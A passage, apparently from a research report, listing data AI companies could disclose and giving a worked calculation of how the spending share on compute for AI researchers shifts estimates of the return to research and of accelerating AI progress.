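| Staff numbers, with researchers and engineers counted separately and by seniority | Growth in human research labor |
| Spending on experiment compute over time and by field | Whether experiments are a bottleneck |
| Spending on compute that runs AI researchers, over time and by field | Growth in AI research labor |
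| Total research spending, with an index of input prices | Growth in research effort as a whole |
| Results of agents, people and mixed teams on real training problems at different budgets | What additional spending on each of them achieves |

They also ask for the share of technical advances that AI produces, randomized trials of how much a more capable model raises researchers' productivity, and interviews with staff about where AI is still weak.

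The share of research spending that goes to compute for AI researchers could change forecasts considerably. The return to research, r, depends on how fast research effort grows, which Cunningham and colleagues calculate as an average of the growth rates of its inputs, weighted by their share of spending. Suppose staff doubles in a year and accounts for 30% of spending, experiment compute triples, and compute for AI researchers grows 100-fold. Research effort grows 2.8-fold if AI researchers account for 1% of spending and experiments for 69%, but 3.8-fold if the shares are 10% and 60%. If algorithmic efficiency triples over the same year, r is 1.09 in the first case, which is above the threshold for accelerating progress, and 0.83 in the second, which is below it.

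These data would help estimate r but not λ. To estimate λ, companies would also have to publish how many instances worked on each project, for how long, with how many chips, and how the project's score changed over time.
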